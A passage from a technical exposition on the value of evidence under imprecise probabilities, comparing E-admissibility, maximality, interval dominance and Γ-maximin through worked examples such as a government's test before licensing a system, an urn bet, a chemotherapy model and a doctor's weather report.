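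These limits can be read as prices. Troffaes follows Walley in treating the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price a person is definitely willing to pay for it. A government that intends to license is definitely willing to pay up to 0.04 to switch to the first testing plan, because the switch would gain at least that much.

At a fee of 0.50, E-admissibility requires the test and maximality doesn't. Licensing untested isn't the best plan at any $p$, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality permits it because every testing plan is worse than licensing untested at some $p$. For example, planning to license after a negative result is 0.46 worse when $p$ is 0.1. At a fee of 3.00, E-admissibility rules out the test, because at every $p$ some untested policy is better by at least 0.48. Maximality still permits the test, because no single untested policy is better at every $p$.

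Mixtures remove this disagreement, as Troffaes's general result implies. Suppose the government could draw lots between the two testing plans, with a probability of about 67% for the one that proceeds after a negative result. Before the fee, this mixture is worth 0.96 more than licensing at every $p$, so a fee below 0.96 would rule out licensing under maximality too. Licensing with a probability of 38% and pausing otherwise is worth $2.28-7.6p$, which is more than the first testing plan's $4.8-7.6p-c$ when the fee exceeds 2.52. If the government can't use such mixtures, maximality's wider range is a real difference between the rules.

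Interval dominance gives the widest undecided price range, from 0 to 5.40. Licensing without the test could be worth as much as 4, while the best guarantee from any testing plan is 1.76, so the government can't rule out licensing without the test at any fee, including zero. It could do so only if it were paid more than 2.24 to take the test. It can rule out testing only if the fee exceeds 5.40, because the highest expected value of any testing plan is 5.40 and the best guarantee without the test is 0, from pausing.

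The figure of 5.40 assumes $p=0.1$. At that value the government could get 4 by licensing without testing, so testing would gain it only 1.40. Interval dominance does not account for this because it compares testing with the best guarantee, which comes from a different policy.

The ranges nest this way in every problem because the permissible sets do. If E-admissibility permits both a buying plan and a non-buying plan at some price, the two weaker rules also permit both.

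In the newspaper example from Huntley and Troffaes, the undecided range was 0.58 to 1.58 under maximality. With the same probabilities, it is 0.58 to 1.33 under E-admissibility.

To get the upper figure under maximality, one puts the whole 10% contamination on a dry day that the newspaper forecast correctly. This raises the gain from following the forecast, rather than always taking the waterproof, to 1.58. The gain over never taking it is only 1.08, because a walker without a waterproof does equally well on that day. The classical value under this function is the smaller of the two gains, 1.08. The classical value is largest when the contamination is split evenly between correctly forecast dry days and correctly forecast rainy days. Both gains are then 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.33.

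The lower ends agree because a walker who buys the paper has only one sensible plan, to follow the forecast. Perfect information also leaves only one sensible plan, because someone who knows the state takes the best option in it. The government's test leaves more than one, and its lower end falls from 0.96 to 0.04 when maximality replaces E-admissibility.

### The single price under Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin scores each plan by its lower expectation, so it gives a single price with no undecided range. The best guarantee is 0 without the test, from pausing, and 1.76 with it, from pausing after a positive result and licensing after a negative one. A fee lowers the guarantee with the test by the amount of the fee, so the government should buy the test if it costs less than 1.76.

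| Rule | Prices for the government's test | Prices for perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | 0.96 to 2.52 | 5 to 7 |
| Maximality | 0.04 to 3.76 | 5 to 8 |
| Interval dominance | 0 to 5.4 | 2 to 9 |
| Γ-maximin | 1.76 | 6 |

In both columns the Γ-maximin price lies within the range of classical values. Iskandar shows that for perfect information this price can lie above that range but never below it. His example has two states and two strategies. The first strategy gains 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2, and the second does the opposite. Nothing is known about the states, so the probability $x$ of state 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

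Someone who learns the state can always gain 1. The best uninformed choice is worth $|2x-1|$, so the classical value of the information is $1-|2x-1|$. This is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 1 when $x$ is one half. But for every strategy, some function in the set makes a loss of 1 certain, so the best guarantee without the information is −1. Under Γ-maximin, the information is therefore worth 1 − (−1) = 2, twice the highest classical value.

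The excess arises because Γ-maximin evaluates each strategy under a different probability function. It evaluates the first as if state 2 were certain and the second as if state 1 were certain. Under any single function, at least one of the strategies has an expected value of 0 or more. At a price of 1.50, Γ-maximin recommends buying, which guarantees −0.50 instead of −1. E-admissibility forbids the purchase because the price is too high under every function in the set. Maximality permits it because 1.50 falls within that rule's undecided range of 0 to 2.

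If the person could toss a fair coin to choose between the strategies, the expected value would be 0 in every state. The best guarantee without information would rise from −1 to 0, and the Γ-maximin price would fall from 2 to 1, the top of the classical range. Iskandar shows that when all mixtures are available, the price of perfect information cannot exceed the top of that range. So half of the original price of 2 reflects the lack of a way to hedge, which the coin would provide without any information about the states. In the policy example, mixtures don't change the Γ-maximin price because, without the test, any chance of licensing or proceeding would reduce the guarantee below the 0 that pausing provides.

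Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, defines the value of a study for someone who chooses step by step, waiting for the data and then picking the option with the best worst case. With a single probability function, a more informative study is never worth less than a less informative one. Lim proves that this remains true for the step-by-step chooser, with or without randomising, if all the functions in the credal set agree about whatever the data could help to reveal and differ only about matters that the data cannot settle.

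One of Lim's examples is a trial that measures a policy's effect in one population when the decision concerns another. The functions assign the same probabilities to the effect in the first population but different probabilities to how far the second departs from it. The government's credal set lacks this structure, because its functions assign different probabilities to danger, which is what the test bears on. For this test, though, choosing step by step by Γ-maximin still leads to the same testing plan.

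### A chemotherapy model

The engineering paper *Applying Information Economics and Imprecise Probabilities to Data Collection in Design* offers a method for bounding the value of information when designers have to estimate distributions from samples. Iskandar does something similar for a medical decision, using a chemotherapy model on which health economists often test their methods. The choice is between standard care and a drug that makes side effects less likely to lead to a hospital stay. The drug costs more, and the model values each additional year of life in full health at £20,000.

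There are three defensible ways to summarise the drug's effect, two sources for how often patients need hospital care without the drug, and two for how many die in hospital. Combining these gives twelve probability functions, and the credal set contains all their weighted averages. One of the twelve serves as the reference that a conventional analysis would use.

| Probability function | Better treatment | Value of perfect information per patient |
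|---|---|---|
| Reference | drug | £329 |
| Smallest value | drug | £84 |
| Largest value among the twelve | standard care, by a narrow margin | £349 |
| Largest value in the whole set | tie | £514 |

Within the set, the drug is better if one relies only on the trial evidence, and standard care is better if one discounts that evidence heavily. The smallest value comes from one of the original twelve functions, as the concavity result requires. The largest comes from a mixture of two of them, weighted 37% and 63%, at which the treatments tie. The Γ-maximin value is about £189.

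Iskandar compares the range with three thresholds for the value per patient that would justify acquiring the information. If the threshold is the price of the information, the derivation above turns his robustness check into advice for someone who follows E-admissibility.

| Price per patient | Reference function | E-admissibility | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | buy | must buy | buy |
| £250 | buy | may do either | don't buy |
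| £800 | don't buy | must not buy | don't buy |

The rules disagree only at a price of £250. A conventional analysis would recommend buying because it values the information at £329, which is £79 more than the price, but £245 of that value depends on using the reference function rather than the least favourable one. Γ-maximin recommends not buying. E-admissibility and maximality both leave the choice open. Maximality's undecided range for perfect information also starts at £84 and extends to at least £514.

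At prices between £349 and £514, whether E-admissibility permits buying the information depends on whether the credal set includes weighted averages of the twelve functions. Iskandar includes them, although he doesn't defend any particular weights. Someone who thought exactly one of the twelve functions was right, and so left out the averages, would have an undecided range of £84 to £349 and would have to refuse the information at £400.

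No actual study provides perfect information, so these figures are upper limits on what any study could be worth. At £800, no trial would be worth buying. At £50, perfect information is worth its price, but a particular trial may not be. Under the reference function, a trial with 150 patients in each arm is worth £243 per patient, just under a £250 price, and one with 2,000 in each arm is worth £320.

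Across the twelve functions, the value of the larger trial runs from about £78 to £339. The range over the whole credal set may be wider in both directions because a trial is an imperfect test. A price of £250 lies between the two calculated values, so buying the trial at that price is undecided under E-admissibility. At £50, buying is permissible, but whether it is required depends on mixtures that the twelve calculations don't cover.

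## When free evidence is refused and useless evidence is bought

The prices in the previous section are for a decision maker who picks a whole plan and keeps to it. Under E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin, such a person never pays to avoid evidence, because they could always take it and ignore it. But many people can't commit to a plan. They choose afresh at each step and can only predict what they will do later, so free evidence can have negative value for them.

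### Paying not to know

The clearest case involves a bettor who doesn't know how ten black marbles are divided between urns X and Y. Bradley and Steele offer the bettor the earlier bet on black, which wins 3 or loses 1.

Before anyone names the urn that the marble will come from, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and an agent using any of the four decision rules takes it. Hearing either urn named widens the probability to anything from 0 to 1, so the expected value can be anything from −1 to 3. An agent using Γ-maximin compares the lowest value, −1, with the 0 from declining, and declines.

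A bettor who uses Γ-maximin and looks ahead can foresee that hearing the urn's name will lead to no bet, which is worth 0, while not hearing it will lead to a bet worth 1. So the bettor will pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told which urn it is.

Γ-maximin is like a game against an opponent who divides the marbles. If the opponent has to divide them before the announcement, a division that hurts on X helps the bettor equally on Y. If the opponent divides them after the announcement, the named urn can be left with no black marbles. So whichever urn is named, the bettor worries that it has no black marbles, although this can't be true of both urns.

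Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published a similar decision problem in 2008, in a paper called *Is Ignorance Bliss?* Bradley and Steele present the difficulty as a conflict among three claims:

- It is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.
- A rational person may have imprecise probabilities.
- Every plausible decision rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence.

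Bradley and Steele prefer Good's definition, on which evidence is free if getting it doesn't change the options or their payoffs. Learning the urn's name is free in this sense. Evidence could instead be defined as free only if a person following their own decision theory would not pay to avoid it, but that would make the first claim trivial because it would be true by definition.

### A divided committee

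Good's theorem seems to offer a better way out, because it holds for each function in the credal set. Bradley and Steele imagine the set as a committee that includes Mrs Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White, who is sure that they are all in Y. Mrs Black would like to hear the name, then bet if it is X and decline if it is Y, a plan she values at 1.5. Mr White would also like to hear the name, but he would bet if it is Y and decline if it is X, and he too expects 1.5. Every other member also values learning the name at 1 or more, so it looks as if the committee should never pay to avoid learning it.

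Each member's figure is wrong because it is based on that member controlling the later choice, when the whole committee will make it. If the committee uses Γ-maximin, Mrs Black and Mr White both know that it will decline the bet whatever the announcement, so both agree that it is better not to listen.

If the committee uses maximality, nobody can predict its choice, because betting and declining are both permissible after either announcement. Bradley and Steele therefore give learning a set of values under each function, with one value for each combination of later choices. The values for Mrs Black are as follows.

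| What the committee does after learning | Value to Mrs Black |
|---|---|
| Bets on X, declines on Y | 1.5 |
| Bets on both | 1 |
| Declines both | 0 |
| Declines on X, bets on Y | −0.5 |

They then extend maximality to options that have several values. An option is rejected only if, under every function, its highest value is below the lowest value of some rival. Paying $\delta$ to avoid the news and then betting is worth $1-\delta$ to every member. Since $1-\delta$ is less than 1.5, Mrs Black's figures are enough to keep learning permissible. Her figures also keep paying permissible unless $\delta$ is above 1.5.

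That limit is surprisingly high. Someone who pays 1.2 to avoid the news and then bets has an expected value of −0.2, and could have had 0 by listening and declining the bet. The extended rule permits the payment because Mrs Black fears that the committee will bet on the wrong urn. Γ-maximin *requires* people to pay for ignorance, but only up to 1. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, extends maximality differently and considers only two outcomes of learning, always betting and never betting. The limit for the urn bettor is then also 1.

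### Why learning is always permitted

Bradley and Steele prove that their extended rule never forbids free evidence. Take any function $p$ in the credal set. Whatever result $e_k$ the observation gives, the option that is then best under $p$ is E-admissible, and therefore maximal. So the decision maker might always choose that option after learning, and by Good's theorem this is worth at least as much under $p$ as the best choice now. Therefore, no function in the set makes choosing now better than every possible value of learning, so the rule does not forbid learning.

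The same proof works for E-admissibility, which keeps the option that $p$ ranks highest, but not for Γ-maximin, which can discard that option. After "X", for instance, Γ-maximin discards the bet that Mrs Black wants.

Bradley and Steele respond by weakening the first of their three claims, that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational. They now claim only that avoiding it should never be the sole permissible choice. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard, but Γ-maximin does not.

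The weaker standard allows people to pay for ignorance in more cases than the urn example suggests. Bradley and Steele's extended rule permits such payments in the policy example, even though the government's test cannot cause dilation, where every possible result widens a range of probabilities. This conflicts with their statement that these rules apparently permit paying for ignorance only in cases that involve dilation.

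Suppose the test is free. The government would pause after a positive result, but after a negative one it could license the system or let the developers proceed. An adviser who puts the probability of danger at 0.4 values testing at 1.76 if the government would license after a negative result, but at −2.40 if it would let the developers proceed. Pausing without the test is worth 0. Because of this adviser, the extended rule lets the government pay up to 2.40 to avoid a free test. A government that follows Γ-maximin would not pay, because it knows it will license after a negative result.

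This conflicts with the earlier result that maximality and E-admissibility require the government to use a free test. That result came from Huntley and Troffaes's method, which lets the decision maker choose among whole plans at the start. For Bradley and Steele, the decision maker can choose only what to do now, and must treat their own later choices as they would treat someone else's. So paying to avoid evidence can become permissible simply because a later choice is open, even if the evidence causes no dilation.

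### Could another rule do better?

Bradley and Steele doubt that any plausible rule could rule out all such payments. Their argument concerns two axioms of expected utility theory. *Ordering* requires that a person can rank any two options, if only as equally good. *Independence* requires that a preference between two options does not change when both are combined with the same chance of a third. A rule for imprecise probabilities has to violate at least one of these axioms. Γ-maximin violates only independence, and maximality violates only ordering.

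They show how violating independence can lead a player to refuse evidence, using a decision tree that Seidenfeld published in 1988. In the earlier example with a die and a coin, a player who follows Γ-maximin and bets before the roll picks the first bet, which guarantees 3 when averaged over the die. A player who has seen the die land odd picks the second, which guarantees only 1 on the same average. A player who chooses step by step will therefore pay up to 2 to avoid seeing the die before picking a bet, although the die reveals nothing about the coin.

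The same tree works against any rule that keeps ordering and reverses preferences in this way. Such rules sometimes require people to pay to avoid evidence, whereas rules that give up ordering, like maximality, only permit them to. Bradley and Steele therefore conclude that giving up ordering is better.

This is a strong argument against Γ-maximin for people who choose step by step, but a weaker one for the claim that nothing can improve on maximality. A person could pick one probability function from the credal set at the start and use it to settle every later choice. Each choice would be E-admissible, and by Good's theorem the person would never pay to avoid free evidence. But they would behave exactly like someone with a single probability function, which the evidence gave them no reason to adopt. A milder remedy is to keep the whole credal set but decide in advance what to do after each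 result.

### Committing to a plan

Let $q$ be the share of urn X's marbles that are black. A bettor who can commit to a plan has these choices.

| Plan | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, bet anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learn, bet only on X | $2q-0.5$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Learn, bet only on Y | $1.5-2q$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Learn, never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay $\delta$ not to learn, bet | $1-\delta$ | $1-\delta$ | $1-\delta$ |

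Under every probability function, learning the name and betting anyway is better by $\delta$ than paying to avoid it, so all four rules now forbid the payment. Under Γ-maximin, the news is worth exactly 0. Under E-admissibility, the bettor may either buy or decline the news at prices between 0 and 0.5, so a bettor who can commit may pay to hear the name that a step-by-step bettor would pay to avoid.

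Iskandar proves a general version of this for Γ-maximin. If the available plans include those that ignore the evidence, the evidence can't have negative value. A plan that ignores the evidence has the same lower expectation as the corresponding choice without it, so the best plan guarantees at least as much as the best choice without the evidence.

His example shows why the condition matters. A signal and a hidden state are each either 0 or 1. Under one function in the credal set they always match, and under another they never do. A risky option gains 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't, and a safe option pays 0. Without the signal, the safe option guarantees 0. A person who has to take the risky option after one value of the signal and the safe option after the other can guarantee no more than −0.5. If the person may ignore the signal, they can guarantee 0 again.

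Iskandar concludes that the value of information can't be negative when health economists rank research projects, because nobody has to act on inconclusive evidence. But being free to ignore evidence doesn't guarantee this. The urn bettor is free to bet after hearing "X", but will decline if they apply Γ-maximin at that point. The theorem applies only to people who will carry out the plan they chose. A health agency that will apply Γ-maximin again once a study's results arrive could still expect to do worse because of the study.

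Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should carry out such a plan. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* reviews the debate and calls people who keep to their plans resolute. Their defenders, including David Gauthier, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, point out that people who choose step by step can end up with something worse than a plan they could have followed. It also seems inconsistent to think that the best plan is to bet if the urn is X, and then to refuse when it is X. Lara Buchak adds that being resolute fits the view that a person is one agent who lasts through time rather than a series of separate selves.

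The main objection, which Patrick Maher and Katie Steele have pressed, is that a resolute person must sometimes choose what they now like less. People usually expect what they have just learned to affect what they do, and an old plan may look like a poor reason to act against a present preference.

This objection is strong against a resolute follower of Γ-maximin, who ranks declining above betting after hearing "X" but has to bet anyway. It is much weaker against someone who uses E-admissibility. If every function gave the result a positive probability, each part of an E-admissible plan is permissible when the time comes to carry it out, so the person never has to choose something that the rule forbids. A bettor who hears "X" may bet or decline, and does whichever they had planned.

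The policy example works in the same way. The government could announce before the test that it will license the system if the result is negative. Licensing is still permissible after a negative result, so the government can keep its promise without doing anything it would then reject. With the promise in place, every adviser can value testing at 1.76 or more, so none has a reason to fear the test. The remaining difficulty is practical, because a later government may not feel bound by the promise, though a law may be harder to reverse than an announcement.

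### Other defences of evidence

Ye proposes a general principle for resolute people: if two experiments are free, they should prefer the more informative one. One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's results, but not the reverse. For example, suppose that a test is right 90% of the time. If someone misreports its result at random one time in eight, the reports are right 80% of the time:

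$$0.9\times\tfrac78+0.1\times\tfrac18=0.8$$

Someone with the better test can therefore imitate any plan that the worse test allows, and can also follow plans that it doesn't. Judged before the experiment, a larger choice of plans can't hurt them if they will follow the best one.

The principle doesn't depend on expected utility theory. For rules that return a set of permissible options, Ye requires only that adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option permissible, which is true of all four rules here. But "more evidence is better" has to be read cautiously with these rules, because a resolute urn bettor is permitted to plan to bet only on X, and if X has no black marbles, this plan is worth 1.5 less than betting without the news. The principle does imply that a resolute person who uses maximality or E-admissibility is not permitted to pay to avoid the news.

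Ye also mentions Das (2023), who defends the value of free evidence for people who follow a particular decision rule for imprecise probabilities. Like resolute choice, Das's proposal restricts how a person's choices at different times fit together.

Molinari tries to show, without appealing to people's choices, that those with imprecise probabilities value evidence. On this account, a person values evidence if they treat their better-informed future self as an expert. The simplest precise version requires anyone who knows the expert's probability range for an event to adopt the same range. The urn bettor violates this requirement, which is the point of White's objection to dilation. Molinari rejects the requirement and proposes two weaker ones, Strong and Weak Total Trust. People who update by pointwise conditioning satisfy both.

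Molinari's result answers the objection that imprecise probabilities prevent people from respecting evidence in their beliefs. But as Molinari acknowledges, a person who defers to their informed self in this sense may still lose money by paying to avoid becoming informed.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that rationality can require even a person with a single probability function to refuse free and relevant information, if they are unsure that they will update by Bayes' rule. That person is much like Mrs Black, who has no objection to the urn's name but doubts that the committee will use it as she would. Either can remove the reason for refusing by settling in advance how to respond to the evidence.

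### Paying for evidence that is irrelevant

An agent who can commit to a plan has no reason to pay to avoid evidence, but some rules then permit the opposite mistake of paying for useless evidence. Take options A and B from Seidenfeld's example, which pay 1 on opposite outcomes of an event E whose probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose someone offers, for a fee of 0.1, to toss a fair coin that is independent of E before the agent chooses.

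The plan "A on heads, B on tails" is worth 0.5 before the fee and 0.4 after it, whatever the probability of E. Maximality permits this purchase, and would permit any fee up to 0.25, because A is worth less than the plan at one end of the range and B is worth less at the other. Γ-maximin is worse, since it requires the purchase at any fee below 0.25, because the toss raises the guaranteed expected value by 0.25. E-admissibility forbids the purchase at any fee above zero, because at every probability of E at least one of A and B is worth 0.5 or more.

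The fee buys a hedge that the person could get for free by tossing their own coin. If they can do that, the free toss beats the paid one under every function, so maximality and Γ-maximin also forbid the purchase. The problem therefore arises only for decision makers who can't randomize for themselves. If the government in the policy example were in this position, maximality would let it pay up to 1 for a coin toss to choose between licensing and pausing, while E-admissibility would not let it pay anything.

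E-admissibility gives this protection only if every function in the credal set treats the evidence as irrelevant. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show how the protection can fail. A doctor must choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 works if the patient does not have a certain allergy, and treatment 2 works if the patient has it. Success is worth 1. The doctor can also pay 0.01 to learn the weather, then use treatment 1 if it is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny. Two experts disagree about both the allergy and the weather, but each regards the two as independent.

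| | Probability of allergy | Probability of sun | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Follow the weather, after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If the credal set contains only the experts' two functions, following the weather is best under neither, so E-admissibility forbids it. But many theorists, including Levi, require a credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Following the weather is best under the equal mixture, so requiring convexity makes it E-admissible. The doctor could then permissibly pay up to 0.06 for the weather report.

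The mixture treats the weather as relevant because sunshine favours expert 2, who thought it more likely and who also thinks the allergy more likely. Under the equal mixture, learning that it is sunny raises the probability of the allergy from 0.50 to 0.56. In general, let the experts' probabilities for the allergy be $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their probabilities for sun be $s_1$ and $s_2$. A mixture that gives expert 1 a weight of $w$ has a covariance between the two events of

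$$w(1-w)(a_1-a_2)(s_1-s_2).$$

This is zero if the experts agree about either event. A coin that everyone knows to be fair therefore stays irrelevant under any mixture of the functions, and E-admissibility still forbids paying for the toss. The problem can arise only if the experts disagree about the probability of the irrelevant event.

The formula also helps with the chemotherapy model from the previous section, where a mixture gave the highest value of perfect information, £514. The two functions in that mixture use different evidence about the drug's effect but the same sources for hospital admissions and deaths. If each function treats the drug's effect as independent of the other inputs, the mixture does too, so the £514 does not come from a correlation created by mixing.

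Whether the doctor's credal set should include the mixtures depends on what the set represents. If the doctor thinks that one of the experts is right about both questions, then sunshine is some evidence about which one, and a small fee for the weather report is reasonable. If the set is meant to record the experts' shared judgment that the weather has no bearing on allergies, the mixtures contradict the one thing they agree on. Seidenfeld and colleagues take the second view in this example and don't require convexity. They also prove that, under their rule, any two different sets of functions permit different options on some finite menu, so including the mixtures can change what a person may do.

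The doctor might instead pay for the report first and choose the treatment afterwards. Seidenfeld and colleagues state, without giving a derivation, that the rules they endorse for such problems forbid the payment whether or not the set includes the mixtures. Bradley and Steele's step-by-step version of E-admissibility forbids the payment if the set contains only the two experts' functions, but permits it if the mixtures are included, because the doctor might go on to base the treatment on the weather. Theorists who agree on E-admissibility for a single choice can still disagree about when to pay for evidence.

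A later paper, *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, works out what follows from judging one event irrelevant to choices about another. The consequences are very strong, and the paper suggests they might be used to argue for E-admissibility. Someone who finds it absurd to pay for a weather report before choosing an allergy treatment would then have a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality, even if they had no view about mixtures.

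## Putting a figure on a narrower set

Ruling out an option helps a decision maker only if they might have chosen it and will now choose something better. In the policy example, licensing and pausing are both E-admissible before the test, and a positive result leaves only pausing. The government then gains nothing if it would have paused anyway, but if it would have licensed the system, it gains between 0.15 and 8.55, depending on which probability in the updated range is right.

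A negative result rules out pausing but also makes proceeding permissible. A government that would have paused gains between 3.14 and 5.46 if it now licenses. If it lets the developers proceed, it could gain up to 7.30 or lose up to 4.29. A government that would have licensed and now lets them proceed could gain up to 1.84 or lose up to 7.43. So the test's value depends on which permissible option the government picks before and after the test, as well as on which options are permissible.

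### Counting the options

The simplest measure of narrowing is the number of permissible options. Two options are permissible before the test, one after a positive result, and two after a negative result. The expected number after the test is therefore 1 plus the probability of a negative result, or $1.8-0.6p$, which falls from 1.74 at $p=0.1$ to 1.56 at $p=0.4$.

This number doesn't capture most of what the test does. After a negative result the count is still two, even though pausing is no longer permissible and proceeding now is. The count also depends on how finely the options are divided. If the government can carry out one of its policies in two equivalent ways, for example by giving the licensing job to either of two agencies, that policy could be counted as one option or two.

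| Duplicated policy | Permissible before the test | Expected number after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.56 to 1.74 |
| License | 3 | 2.12 to 2.48 |
| Pause | 3 | 2 |
| Proceed | 2 | 2.12 to 2.48 |

The decision is the same in every row, but the expected number goes up in the last one, as if the test made the government less decided. Merging exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem. A second licensing scheme worth $6.1-20.5p$ is nearly identical to the first, but it is the best option when $p$ is below 0.2, so the two schemes still count separately.

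A better test can get a worse score. If the test were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the expected number of permissible policies would be 1.58 to 1.82, slightly more than before. This is because only a positive result cuts the list to one, and a more accurate test gives fewer false alarms, so it cuts the list less often.

The count also favours permissive decision rules. Interval dominance permits all three policies before the test and the same policies as E-admissibility afterwards. By this measure, the test is three to five times as valuable to a government that uses interval dominance as to one that uses E-admissibility, only because interval dominance rejects fewer policies before the test.

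### The cost of an arbitrary pick

A more useful measure is how much a permissible choice can cost. Under a probability function $p$, let $r_0(p)$ be the shortfall of the option picked without the evidence, meaning how much less it is worth than the best option by $p$. Let $r_1(p)$ be the expected shortfall of the options picked after the evidence. The best choice without the evidence is worth $g(p)$ and the best plan with it is worth $W(p)$, so the picks are worth $g(p)-r_0(p)$ and $W(p)-r_1(p)$. Free evidence therefore gains

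$$V(p)+r_0(p)-r_1(p),$$

where $V(p)$ is the classical value of the evidence. Good's theorem guarantees that $V(p)$ is never negative, but says nothing about the shortfalls. For someone with a single probability function, both are zero. For someone with a credal set, evidence is worth more than its classical value if it makes arbitrary picks less costly, and less if it makes them more costly.

The next table shows the worst that a permissible choice can do at four values of $p$, with a free test and without one.

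| $p$ | Worst value, no test | Worst value, test | Largest shortfall, no test | Largest shortfall, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.04 | 4.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 0.4 | −2.00 | −2.40 | 2.00 | 4.16 |

Over the whole range, the test lowers the worst expected value from −2 to −2.4. Both figures occur at $p=0.4$, the first if the government licenses without testing and the second if it lets the developers proceed after a negative result. So free evidence can hurt a careless chooser even without the dilation that occurs in Bradley and Steele's urn example. But if $p$ is below 1/3, even the worst permissible response to the test is better than the worst permissible choice without it. A government that tossed a fair coin whenever two policies were permissible would gain between 0.68 and 2.72 from the test.

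The danger depends heavily on how accurate the test is.

| Accuracy | Permissible if positive | Permissible if negative | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | −2.00 |
| 60% | license, pause | license, pause | −2.00 |
| 70% | license, pause | proceed, license | −9.44 |
| 80% | pause | proceed, license | −2.40 |
| 90% | pause | proceed, license | 1.80 |

For a careless chooser, a test that is right 70% of the time is far more dangerous than one that is right 60% of the time. A negative result from the 70% test lowers the bottom of the range for the probability of danger to 0.045, just enough to make proceeding permissible. But if the probability was 0.4 before the test, it is still 0.22 after that result, and proceeding is a very bad choice. The 60% test is too weak to make proceeding permissible. The worst evidence for such a chooser is strong enough to make a risky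 option permissible but too weak to show whether it is safe.

### How much of the credal set favours an option

An option is E-admissible whether it is best under nearly every function in the credal set or under only one. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguish these cases by measuring the part of the credal set in which an option is best. If the functions are the opinions of a committee of experts, this measure is how much the experts could differ and still agree on that option.

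Their first measure, the maximal extent, is the greatest distance between any two probability functions under which the option is best. In one of their examples, an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and the two E-admissible options are a bet on the event and an equal bet against it. The bet on the event is best from 0.5 to 0.8, giving it a maximal extent of 0.3, and the bet against it is best from 0.3 to 0.5, giving it a maximal extent of 0.2.

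With more than two states, the region in which an option is best can be long in one direction and very thin in the others, and the maximal extent measures only the length. To account for the thinness, the second measure, the uniform extent, is half the width of the largest regular block of functions that fits inside the region. With two states, this is half the maximal extent, here 0.15 and 0.1. In a larger example with ten stocks and five economic scenarios, two stocks are E-admissible. The second ranks higher by maximal extent, at 0.2 against about 0.152, but both have a uniform extent of 0.025. Jansen and colleagues consider the maximal extent too optimistic and the uniform extent sometimes too pessimistic, and recommend reporting both.

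A third measure in the same paper covers options just outside the E-admissible set. A maximal option may need different functions to beat different rivals, and the measure is how far apart those functions have to be. The stock with the highest lower expectation is not E-admissible, but it needs a distance of only 0.01, which a count of permissible options would not show. The paper suggests that one could reasonably prefer this stock to both E-admissible stocks.

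In the policy example, licensing has a maximal extent of 0.2 before the test and pausing has 0.1. After a negative result, licensing has 0.093 and proceeding has 0.023. The figure for licensing has roughly halved, but only because the whole range is narrower. The share of the range that favours licensing has grown from 67% to 80%.

These shares depend on how one measures distance. Proceeding is best over 20% of the range if one measures the functions by their probabilities after a negative result, 25% if one uses their starting probabilities, and 36% on a log-odds scale. The evidence doesn't require the log-odds scale, but its advantage is that a test of known accuracy moves every function by the same amount, so the share is the same whether one measures before or after the result.

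The extents also don't depend on how much is at stake. If every payoff were ten times as large, the test would be worth ten times as much, but the extents would be the same. They are useful for describing a credal set and can help to break a tie, but they can't measure how much the test is worth.

### Breaking the tie

Iskandar notes that E-admissibility needs a further convention before it yields a single value for information. A tie-breaking rule can supply one. Under the best-known such rule, Isaac Levi's, the decision maker first rejects every option that is not E-admissible and then picks the safest of the rest (Levi 1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*). "Safest" can mean the option with the highest lower expectation or the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the policy example, both meanings lead to the same picks.

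The next table compares this rule with two others. All three pause after a positive result.

| Tie-break | Pick without the test | Pick after a negative result | Gain from a free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lower expectation | pause | license | $4.8-7.6p$: 1.76 to 4.04 |
| Best over most of the range | license | license | $12.4p-1.2$: 0.04 to 3.76 |
| Highest upper expectation | license | proceed | $2-6p$: −0.40 to 1.40 |

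The tie-break can determine whether the test helps or harms. At $p=0.4$, a government that follows Levi's second-stage rule gains 1.76 from the test, while one that follows the optimistic rule loses 0.40, although both have the same credal set and see the same result.

Most of the cautious government's gain of 4.04, the highest figure in the table, comes from correcting a poor tie-break, not from making especially good use of the test. At $p=0.1$ the classical value is only 1.40. The cautious government gains more because without the test it would have paused, which is 4 worse than licensing at that probability. With the test, its caution leaves it only 1.36 worse off.

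The optimistic government would not see the test as harmful either. It judges its prospects by the highest expected value it could have, and the test raises that value from 4 to 5.40. The loss appears only when $p$ is above 1/3, and this government chooses by looking at the low end of the range.

Caution doesn't guarantee that free evidence will help, either. In the example of the ten black marbles divided between two urns, Levi's second-stage rule gives the same result as Γ-maximin. A bettor who applies the rule again after hearing the urn's name declines the bet, because declining is then permissible and safer. Hearing the name therefore makes this bettor worse off by 1. An optimistic bettor would still bet, and so would lose nothing by hearing the name.

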